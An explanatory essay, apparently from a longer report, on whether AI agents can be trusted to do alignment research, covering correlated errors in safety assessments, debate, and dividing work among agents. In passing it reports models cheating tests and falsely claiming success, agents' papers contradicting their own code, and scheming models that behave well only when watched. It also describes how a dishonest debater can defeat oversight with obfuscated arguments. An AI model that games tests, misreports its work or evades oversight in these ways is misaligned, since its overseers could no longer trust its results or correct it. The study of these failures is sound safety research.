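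- Every test question and every answer from the model, along with the scores. If another language model did the grading, outsiders also need its version and instructions, so that they can grade the answers again with a different model or by hand.
- The version of the model that ran the agents, the dates of use, the full prompts, the sampling settings and the software that connected the model to its tools.
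- The random seeds and the result of each repeated run, as well as the average.
- A complete log of every attempt, including failed and abandoned ones, and the rule for choosing the winner.
- The web pages the agents relied on, with dates and, where copyright allows, saved copies.
- Every point at which a person chose a direction, corrected an error or stopped a run. The same record can later help to assign credit.
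- The computing time and money spent, including on failed attempts.
- A plain statement of what outsiders cannot repeat, and why. If the result depends on a model that only its developer can train, readers should know that before they rely on it.

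## Can many sound results add up to a wrong safety judgement?

Even if outsiders could reproduce every study in a body of alignment research, someone would still have to decide what the studies together imply about a new model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could make developers confident that a dangerous model is safe, even when every individual result is correct and no agent has tried to deceive anyone.

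The final judgement is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It may take the form of a risk report, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) or one person's opinion. Before releasing the model, a developer wants this estimate to show a low risk. The estimate also has to be calibrated, which means that among many models given a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% really are scheming.

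Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of agents that passes assessment helps to assess the next. They consider how the plan could fail because the developers wrongly believe they have aligned the next model. They set aside cases where agents sabotage the research, and cases where everyone knows that nobody has found a way to align the next model.

The argument has four premises. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies. They have to combine many uncertain results whose errors may be linked. Agents' errors may be harder to spot than people's. And it may be too late to correct mistakes in the usual way, by trying again.

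### Measuring alignment by proxy

Developers can't safely give a model the chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and measurements of the model's internal workings, and have to judge how much these reveal. People making models more capable have less of this problem because their benchmarks usually measure something close to what they want.

Carlsmith agrees that the decisive test is off limits but doesn't think this makes prediction impossible. Someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab anyone with it. The lack of a decisive test is worrying only if there is also reason to think that the new situation differs from the tested ones in a way that matters.

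Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the paper with Bowkis and two others, gave such a reason in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He expects a shift when models pass human ability, because all the existing evidence comes from models whose work people can still supervise. He recalled Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

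The interviewer objected that a far more capable model would surely apply the lesson to poetry too. Irving agreed that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much. One anecdote about an old chatbot is weak evidence for a shift at superhuman ability, but it does show that a model can pass every test its developers thought of and fail as soon as it acquires a new skill.

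### Ten reassuring papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but simple ones show how large the effect of this shared assumption can be.

Suppose each paper reports a reassuring finding with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One such finding is then three times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the ten papers are independent, the ratios multiply:

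$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{10} = 3^{10} \approx 59{,}000$$

A developer who began with a 20% suspicion that the model was scheming would now put the chance at about 1 in 236,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that in this case all ten papers come out reassuring whatever the truth. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9^{10}}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^{10}} \approx \frac{0.414}{0.100} \approx 4.1$$

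The same developer should still put the chance of scheming at nearly 6%. Each paper may have no flaw except the assumption, and a reviewer who shares it will find nothing to correct.

Writing more papers of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Papers, all reassuring | Ratio in favour of safety if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
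| 10 | 59,000 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 2.1 |

After the fourth paper, each further success weakens the case that the model is safe. Even a safe model should produce a disappointing result in one test out of ten, so it would pass twenty sound tests in a row only about 12% of the time. An unbroken run of successes is therefore a sign that something may be wrong with the tests.

The developer would do better to examine the assumption. If researchers can reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the same ten papers favour safety by about 35 to 1. If five of the papers instead rely on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10% chance of being false, the ratio is about 38 to 1. A loss of variety in research directions would therefore weaken safety assessments.

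The result also depends on how much a false assumption raises an unsafe model's chance of a reassuring finding. If the chance rises only from 0.3 to 0.6, the ten papers still favour safety by about 570 to 1. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the evidence is strong or weak.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be linked because agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods and concepts. Some links are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique, but a reviewer who compared the papers two at a time would miss others. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

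A link between results can also appear suddenly. Many papers may ignore *gradient hacking*, in which a model manipulates how training changes it, because current models presumably can't do it. If the next model can, all these papers become unreliable at once.

Forecasters and safety engineers have the same difficulty. Some engineers draw a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which others and attaches probabilities to the links. This helps with the links somebody has thought of. An agent could also pick the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer links to map. But then the assessment would depend on which papers the agent picked.

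This premise is the hardest of the four to dispute, because it is mostly arithmetic and applies to any field. But Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how strongly errors are linked in real alignment research.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers make systematic errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find.

The most convincing argument concerns optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of. When people's judgement is flawed, this training removes only the errors they notice. Irving compares this to the board game Go, where a program that trains only against one weak opponent learns moves that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Human scientists also want reviewers' approval, but they haven't been trained to obtain it through millions of adjustments to their brains.

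Agents may also make mistakes unlike any a person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The model might also recognise from small clues in the wording that another AI wrote the test, and a human reviewer would not think to check for that.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because reviewers can learn what to look for and unfamiliar work isn't always hard to understand. Wen and colleagues called one of their agents' methods alien, but they could still describe it in a few lines. It selected training examples partly by whether the teacher's labels agreed with how the strong model already grouped similar texts.

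The evidence as a whole can also mislead, because agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, where separate human teams might make different ones. Agents also produce far more research, so an assessment could draw on thousands of studies whose links nobody can trace, and reviewers in a hurry catch fewer errors.

Finally, aligning a superhuman system may require arguments that people cannot follow. This is a prediction about systems that don't exist yet, though mathematicians have already had trouble following some of OpenAI's manuscripts.

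Bowkis and colleagues point to misbehaviour in current models as an early sign. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these errors and published the figures, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They also cite no experiment that compares how often experts miss errors in agents' research and in human research of similar quality. The premise is a reasonable forecast, but it still needs testing.

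### When a second attempt comes too late

In most fields, scientists eventually abandon wrong ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think that such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, researchers may not discover that an assessment was overconfident until the model is released.

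Carlsmith draws the same contrast between alignment and research on making models more capable. A company can start another training run if an agent's mistake ruins the first, but it may not get a second attempt if the mistake is in a safety case meant to prevent a catastrophe. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay concluded that capabilities research may be easier to automate, and that no amount of effort on alignment would change that.

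Many mistakes will still be reversible. A developer can release a model to a few users, watch it closely and withdraw it. Carlsmith adds that unless a superintelligence could seize power at once, researchers could continue to experiment on it. Learning from mistakes would fail mainly with a scheming model, which behaves well while it is weak or under observation and badly later. The assessment has to establish whether the model is scheming, so a developer can't justify a weak assessment by planning to correct errors later.

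### Would people do any better on their own?

One reply is that human research has the same faults. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people would also make undetected errors in these tasks. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, as saying that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Both men were honest and human, and others in the field still couldn't tell who was right.

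Keeping agents out would therefore not guarantee a sound assessment, and it would leave less research to base one on. Carlsmith's main worry is that AI systems will speed up work on capabilities while alignment has to wait for a small number of slow human researchers.

This reply is an effective argument against having people do everything, but it doesn't make an assessment by agents trustworthy. Developers could also wait. Asked when would be the right time to slow down, Irving answered "now". Carlsmith wants restraint too, but doubts there will be enough of it.

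Irving is not against automation either. He and Jacob Pfau, another of the paper's authors, helped found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to invest heavily in agents for alignment research. But in its founding announcement in 2026, the team said it was not confident that automation would work in time, even if the agents weren't scheming.

Another reply is to give agents only tasks that can be graded. Chen and colleagues chose to work on alignment failures with benchmarks partly because progress on them can be graded, and contrast them with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding information that a model has learned but doesn't output. This would prevent many of the errors that come from training agents on flawed approval, but people would still have to combine the results, and there would be many more results to combine.

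The restriction may also be hard to maintain. People currently invent the scores, such as the PGR, and agents try to raise them. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent scores too, and a subtle flaw in one would then affect every study that used it. If agents never work on the hard-to-supervise tasks, people remain the bottleneck for the part of alignment research that most needs attention.

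Agents might also help remove the bottleneck by finding better ways to evaluate research. The weak-teacher experiment supported this idea only weakly, but the idea is central to Carlsmith's more detailed case for automation.

### Carlsmith's case for automating in stages

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. Most judgements combine the two. For example, a detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems incapable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

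In the same way, people could trust an agent's research partly because they had checked it and partly because they had studied the agent. They could observe its behavior in thousands of situations and examine its internal workings for signs of deception. The harder the work is to check, the more they would have to rely on this evidence about the agent.

He expects experimental alignment research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. In some respects it should be easier, because researchers can inspect and alter a model more freely than a brain, and experiments run at computer speed. Companies also want to automate other sciences, so they have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems.

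Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how training generalises and how to detect schemers.

But Carlsmith himself counts a safety case as partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. His plan therefore includes the task that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, before anyone can rely on an alignment MVP. He is cautiously optimistic that people could manage this first assessment without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, since people are bad at seeing how errors are linked, but they don't show that it is impossible.

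The two sides also address somewhat different questions. Carlsmith mainly asks whether people can safely get AI systems to do research at the level of top human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a chain of assessments that ends in superintelligence. A reader could accept Carlsmith's optimism about the early assessments and still expect the later ones to fail.

### Training on easier tasks

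If human approval is a bad guide on tasks that are hard to supervise, developers could instead train an agent on related tasks that people can mark reliably, and hope that the skill carries over. This carrying over is called *generalisation*.

Suppose developers want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to grade. An agent that predicted them well might have learned a good deal about why models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether it can also design good experiments, someone has to judge the experiments it designs, which people couldn't do reliably in the first place.

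Carlsmith suggests testing whether an agent trained on easier problems also does well on harder ones. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. But every experiment of this kind relies on the step from 2 to 3 being like the step from 1 to 2, so a hundred successful ones could have the same weakness as the ten papers.

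Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when a skill will carry over, so they don't need to check the final task. Otherwise, they need a better way to check it.

### Debate and other forms of oversight

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided. Most methods break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, which Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because a liar's opponent can point to the step where the argument goes wrong, and the judge has to check only that step.

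In experiments at OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. According to Irving, she found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to block them, but she eventually found one she couldn't block. The dishonest debater would make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only insist that there was a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest debater would reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

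Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. Irving says the problem still has no good solution, and he thinks it could affect any method of scalable oversight, though he isn't certain it will. Current models are also too weak to show how a debate between superhuman models would go. The current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few exchanges, while people can argue for hours.

Bowkis and colleagues add that breaking a question into parts doesn't remove the need for judgement. One part of a safety assessment might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the new model, and experts may disagree about that. Breaking up the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Carlsmith doubts that they always are. He thinks a large team of untrained online workers could not judge new research in string theory, however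 finely someone divided up the task.

Combining the parts is a further problem. A debate typically breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, whose conclusion is true if every step is valid and every premise is true. In a safety assessment, however, each part yields a probability, and these probabilities depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, a judge could evaluate every paper correctly but still overstate the evidence by a factor of about 14,000 by treating the papers as independent.

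Resolution plans to combine experiments with mathematical theory. A theorist can write a simplified model of a debate between superhuman systems and try to prove that honesty wins, which no present experiment can show. Experiments can then test whether real models behave as the theory assumes. A mistake would have to get past both kinds of check to go unnoticed. This has the same advantage as basing the ten papers on two assumptions instead of one. Resolution's founders admit that the proofs will cover only toy cases and that even a formal proof will leave some doubt.

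### Experiments that could settle the dispute

To test these claims, researchers need questions that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. The first is tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for anyone else, with experts supplying the answers and non-experts acting as judges. The second is projects that ended too recently for the agent to have learned the results in training. If a method fails on such questions, researchers have little reason to trust it on a superhuman model. Success would be weaker evidence, because they would still have to guess whether the method works on superhuman systems.

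The claim that agents' errors are harder to spot is probably the easiest to test. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about an earlier paper, proposes giving safety researchers AI outputs without telling them that the outputs contain faults. Researchers who miss simple faults will probably miss subtle ones too. The author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with help from agents.

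Neither design compares agents with people. To make that comparison, reviewers would need to read work by both, without knowing which was which, on questions whose answers became known later. The errors should also arise naturally, because a planted error may be easier or harder to find than one that survived training on human approval. If reviewers missed about as many errors in the human work as in the agents' work, the case for treating automated research as a special danger would be much weaker.

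Another experiment would have agents forecast groups of related events, such as several elections that depend on the same economy, and compare the forecasts with the outcomes. An agent that gives sensible odds for each event but is far too confident about the whole group makes the same mistake as in the ten-paper example. Agents that did well would be more useful for safety assessments, though they would still need to recognise links that nobody had told them about.

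Researchers could test oversight methods by asking non-experts to reach the experts' verdict with the help of a debate. Carlsmith suggests having physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce recent results with an AI that does. He also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether people who missed them can find them with help. The philosophy results would matter more to this dispute, because Carlsmith's plan depends on applying methods from experimental work to conceptual work. A method that helped with physics but not with philosophy would count against the plan.

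Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain as much of the same information as possible. People would then have less to read and fewer links to trace. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and the first would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. But if the original papers all depended on the same false assumption, a perfect score would mean that the new studies contained it too.

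## How should the work be divided between people and agents?

Ten studies that share one assumption are weak evidence that an AI model is safe, so somebody has to make sure researchers try different approaches. Philosophers of science call the way a community spreads its effort over problems and methods the *division of cognitive labour*. Their models explain why capable researchers may all choose the same method, and what can make them spread out. They built these models for people, who compete for credit, and it matters a good deal that agents don't.

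### Why ten people should not all use the best method

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) starts with a fable about 18th-century chemists choosing between the phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the fable, the evidence slightly favours phlogiston until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier raises the probability of his theory from 49% to 51%. If every chemist were perfectly rational, they would all change sides at once. Each chemist's choice would be sensible, but the whole community would then be relying on a theory with only a 51% chance of being right.

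Kitcher gives continental drift as a real example. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks this was good for geology.

A small calculation shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose ten researchers want to stop a model from lying and can use method A or method B. There is a 60% chance that A can work at all and a 40% chance that B can. If a method can work, each person who tries it has a 50% chance of finding out how. With *n* people on a method, the chances of success are

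$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.5^n) \qquad P_B(n) = 0.4\,(1 - 0.5^n)$$

If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1 - P_A)(1 - P_B)$.

| People on A | People on B | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% |
| 9 | 1 | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 72% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 74% |
| 0 | 10 | 40% |

A tenth person working on A adds almost nothing, because if A can work, the other nine will almost certainly make it work. Working alone on B, the same person would have a 20% chance of success.

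The benefit of splitting people between the two methods depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If B can work only in cases where A can too, five people on each have a 59% chance of success, slightly worse than ten on A. If exactly one of the methods can work, the same split succeeds 97% of the time. Kitcher's calculations similarly assume that the methods cannot both succeed. Splitting work across ten variations on one training technique brings little benefit, because they would probably fail for the same reasons.

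Dividing the group is also a mistake when each person contributes very little. Kitcher's formula for the best number of people on the more promising method is

$$n = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2k}$$

where *N* is the size of the group, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that each method can work, and *k* measures how quickly extra people raise the chance of success. With the figures above, the formula gives 5.3 people on A. But if each person had less than about a 4% chance of making a workable method succeed, all ten should use A. A large group, or an easy problem, is a reason to spread out.

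### How competition for credit spreads people out

Researchers who each pick the most promising method will all pick A. Kitcher points out that selfish researchers may do better. Suppose that when a method succeeds, one of the people using it wins a prize, and each of them is equally likely to win. With ten people on A, each has a 6% chance of a prize. Anyone who moves to B alone has a 20% chance, so somebody will move. People keep moving until six are on A and four are on B, when nobody can gain by switching. In this example, that split also gives the best chance of success.

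The prize can fail to draw people to a method that needs several workers before it has any chance of success. No one will switch from method A to method B on their own, because one person working on B would achieve nothing. Kitcher's remedy is the head of a laboratory, who can move a group of workers at once.

Scientists are rewarded mostly with reputation, and the *priority rule* gives it to whoever makes a discovery first. A team that would have finished a week later gets little, however good its work. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) explains this apparent unfairness as a way of allocating researchers. A second discovery usually benefits society little, so rewarding only the first discourages people from joining a crowded race. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the rule can fail to allocate researchers well.

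Losing a race hurts researchers less than the theory assumes. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis in economics, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.5% less likely to publish and received 20% fewer citations. A smaller penalty for coming second gives researchers less reason to leave a popular problem.

Competition can also reduce quality. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists racing to publish, and predicts that the most promising projects will attract the most competitors and be rushed the most. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) criticises Strevens's defence of the rule for assuming that findings will replicate. If the first result may be wrong, a second team does valuable work by testing it, but the rule gives that team little reward. This criticism applies to alignment research, where a developer may rely on a method that nobody outside the company has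 replicated.

### Exploring without knowing the odds

In Kitcher's model, researchers know how likely each method is to succeed and how many people are using it. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists make every day. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models and in 2009 proposed a different kind. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes research as the exploration of an unknown landscape. Each point is a way of approaching a topic, and its height is the value of what a scientist would learn there. Scientists discover the heights only by exploring, and together they can make many discoveries instead of competing for one prize. The lecture notes *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise the model as one about risk-taking and diversity.

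*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2017) extended the model and found that mixing search strategies helped only when the problem was difficult enough. If almost any route on the landscape leads uphill, a community gains little from sending people in different directions.

Communication can also reduce diversity too soon. Suppose a new method works in 55% of trials and the standard one in 50%. The new method has about a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten trials. If everyone sees that result and goes back to the standard method, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. If two groups each run ten trials without seeing the other's results, the chance that both give up is only about 7%.

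*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses a formal model of this problem to show that a community can keep pursuing competing theories in two ways. It can limit the information its members share, or include people whose beliefs are so strong that a few bad results don't change their minds. But a community that does both may never agree on the better theory. The aim is *transient diversity*, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then gives way to agreement.

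The advice to communicate less has much weaker support than the case for transient diversity. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the benefit of fewer connections disappears under other plausible settings of the model, and a real community usually can't tell which settings describe it. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that diversity has a drawback too, since whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

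### Agents have no reputation to win

The agents in Anthropic's experiments had no careers or prizes to compete for. Each was trying to raise a score and could build on whatever the other agents had found. Being first therefore gave them no reason to leave a crowded method, and Strevens's mechanism could not spread them across methods.

The agents also had less natural variety than a group of people. Kitcher lists stubbornness, personal investment and national loyalty among the traits that may keep scientists working on unpopular ideas. Copies of one model will probably agree about which method looks best, and may make the same mistakes while trying it. In the example, each new person on A has an independent 50% chance of making it work. If ten copies tend to get stuck at the same point, the later copies add even less than the formula suggests, so assigning some of them to B becomes more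 important.

A developer could try to imitate the priority rule by rewarding agents for being first. This might encourage the rushing that Hill and Stein's model predicts, and it would give agents a reason to withhold useful findings. Having a person assign the research directions is simpler. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that even human communities need institutions, not just individual incentives, to distribute effort well. Someone running a team of agents has the power of Kitcher's laboratory head and can move nine of them to a new method with one instruction.

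### Nine agents with and without directions

In the weak-teacher experiment, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different, vague direction and let the agents in the other team choose their own directions. The directed team improved faster and reached a higher final score.

To measure variety, Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and methods that use the model's internal workings. The researchers then calculated the Shannon entropy of the distribution:

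$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ideas in family *i*. If all the ideas belong to one family, the entropy is 0 bits. If they are spread equally over eight families, it is 3 bits. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents concentrated on a few families, including self-training. The assigned directions largely prevented this.

More detailed instructions did not help. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that started from these did much worse. The pool was heavily weighted towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded well founded didn't work. Agents given a fixed workflow also did worse than agents given none, because the workflow pushed them into full experiments before they had tried a small test of an idea. These comparisons come from development runs, which the researchers did not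 repeat at full scale.

The authors did a poor job of predicting which directions would work. The agents succeeded in many that the authors had expected to fail. If the authors had assigned only the directions they believed in, they would have lost some of the benefit.

### Human ideas that made no difference

In the study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of guidance by starting 30 runs from an idea written by an experienced researcher. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it after a fair trial. The two groups reached similar scores.

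The researchers then tested whether several human ideas would be better than one. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Teams with five different ideas searched more broadly at first. The entropy of their methods was 1.9 bits, equivalent to an even spread over nearly four families of methods, compared with 1.5 bits for teams that shared one idea. This advantage disappeared after about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to taking 92% of their methods from one family and the rest from another.

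The agents' methods also converged for other failures. Those against power seeking were almost as uniform as those against sycophancy, and 95% of them used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Convergence is sensible if it follows the evidence. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents changed their main training method about halfway through because another one was scoring better. On sycophancy, they stayed with a technique that already dominated the literature, so it is harder to tell whether they tested the alternatives fairly.

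Another experiment suggests that agents sometimes miss good methods. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed agents to train a model only if another Claude model rated the idea as sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best method from this search scored higher than the best from the ordinary search, but did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the two searches' best methods scored about equally, but the one from the new search did much better in the audit. This is weak evidence because there was only one such search for each failure, but it does show that a good method can lie outside the family the agents prefer.

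### How both findings can be true

Wen and colleagues found that directions helped, while Chen and colleagues found that they didn't. The two teams tested different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a team of agents does better when its members start from different ideas. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, the whole team started from one idea, so that comparison tested whether an experienced researcher picks a better starting point than an agent does. A person who is no better than an agent at picking one method can still be useful for getting nine agents to pick different methods.

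This doesn't explain the jailbreak experiment, in which each agent did have its own starting idea. The kind of guidance may matter. An agent given a vague direction can try a similar method when its first attempt fails. An agent given a finished proposal runs out of things to try sooner, and the shared ranking then shows it which other method is doing best. Wen and colleagues' poor results with ready-made ideas fit this explanation, though Claude had written those ideas.

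The problems also differed in difficulty. The best existing method that Wen and colleagues tried on the weak-teacher problem closed less than a quarter of the gap, so it wasn't clear where to look. Jailbreaks have a large literature and several techniques known to help. In Chen and colleagues' ten main searches, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run, which suggests a decent method was not hard to find. Pöyhönen's model would predict more benefit from variety on the harder problem.

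Chen and colleagues' agents also started with a survey of published research, so even teams without a human starting idea had plenty of human ideas to work from. When the researchers removed the survey from one run without web access, the agents closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 29% in a similar run that had it. The experiment shows that one more human proposal adds little to a good literature review, but it doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas.

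Finally, Wen and colleagues compared only one team with directions and one without, so chance may account for some of the difference. The jailbreak comparison, with seven teams of each kind, is more reliable. A better test would give agents vague, distinct directions on both an easy and a hard problem and repeat each condition several times. Until someone does this, assigning different directions seems a low-risk precaution, since it did no clear harm in either study.

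### Teams of agents and agents alone

If nine agents soon converge on one idea, a developer may not need a team. Neither study compared a team with a single agent given the same total time and computing power. In the closest comparison, Chen and colleagues prevented five agents from seeing one another's results. The isolated agents closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy in their first 150 methods, while a normal team closed 23%.

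This appears to favour communication, whereas Zollman advises limiting it, but his argument concerns evidence so noisy that a community may wrongly abandon a good theory. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a method in about half an hour and see a score, so sharing code probably saved them more time than they lost by working less independently.

The six-point difference may also be luck. Each condition was run only once, and the researchers say repeated runs of the same condition differ by more than that. How agents share results also seems to matter. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, agents did best when they could browse local copies of all the other agents' findings, because they came across useful results they would not have known to search for. A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping agents apart until each has tested its own direction and then letting them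 share everything.

### People choose the problem and agents search

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people then refine the best ones. This division has the most evidence behind it, at least for gradable tasks. Agents are cheap enough to run that they can try hundreds of methods, but people still have to decide which behaviour matters and what counts as an improvement. The last step is less well supported, because neither study tested whether people can improve on the methods the agents found.

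Wen and colleagues would use the time this saves for vaguer and riskier research that needs human judgement. They also question how much judgement is needed to choose methods. They suggest that if only an idea's final result counts, a varied set of attempts may work as well as *research taste*, the ability to recognise a promising idea before testing it. People often say that models lack this ability.

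That is plausible when a test takes half an hour, but much less so when a test takes weeks, because trying 150 ideas and keeping the best would take too long. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after a model has been working for days. They suggest training a model to forecast which experiments are worth running, which would in effect be an attempt to automate taste. Until such a model exists, people will have to choose which long experiments to run.

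Agents may also take over some of the work on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that the target model can't easily recognise as a test. Another system, trained on the failures of earlier models, would predict which failures the next model is likely to have. People would then mostly choose among problems and tests that agents had suggested. This would save time, but it would be harder to notice that a test measured the wrong thing if the same model had designed it and was trying to pass it.

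### People as funders, or agents as assistants

Bowkis and colleagues expect that, at a later stage of automation, agents will invent new lines of research and new metrics, while people evaluate the results and decide where resources go. They compare the human role to that of a research funder.

A funder is well placed to protect variety. If nearly every agent proposes method A, the funder can reserve a fifth of the computing budget for method B. But according to Bowkis and colleagues, deciding which directions deserve support, and whether a body of research is broad enough, is itself hard to supervise. In Kitcher's thought experiment, this job belongs to a philosopher-monarch who has complete control over the scientists and never misjudges a theory. People who run agents have most of that control but can misjudge theories.

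Funders would also depend on reports they could not fully check. Lee and colleagues found that most of their agents' papers disagreed with the underlying code or evidence, so a funder who read only the papers would often reward work that the agents had not done. Funders can rely to some extent on a human scientist's reputation and fear of exposure. With agents, they would need to inspect records and pay for replications, which would use up some of the time that automation saved.

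The more cautious arrangement is to use agents as assistants. A researcher might ask how well a research direction would do with a given amount of computing time, or which details of a method affect its results. Wen and colleagues think agents can already investigate such questions at scale. The researcher still decides what to ask and what the answer means. This is slower because people are involved at every step, but it guards against the main faults Kirgis and colleagues observed, such as agents failing to backtrack.

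A single project can combine these arrangements. For example, a developer trying to make a model lie less could have people define lying and build the tests, then give each agent a different research direction, including one or two that the researchers doubt. Each agent would keep to its direction for a fixed number of attempts before seeing the others' scores. Once the agents had found a method that worked on the tests, people would decide, with agents only as assistants, whether the model had become honest or had learned to lie in ways the tests didn't cover.

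## Can an AI agent be an author, and who answers for its errors?

Scientists named as authors on a paper get credit for it, which helps with hiring, promotion and grants. They are also accountable for its claims, so they have to answer for them, correct any that are wrong and bear the consequences. Credit and accountability usually go to the same people, because whoever did the work is best placed to defend it. An AI agent can do most of the work of finding, for example, a way to make a model lie less, but it can't be accountable for the result, so most academic publishers refuse to list one as an author.

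### What publishers require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has one of the most detailed sets of rules. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet four conditions:

1. They contributed substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
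3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, and to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

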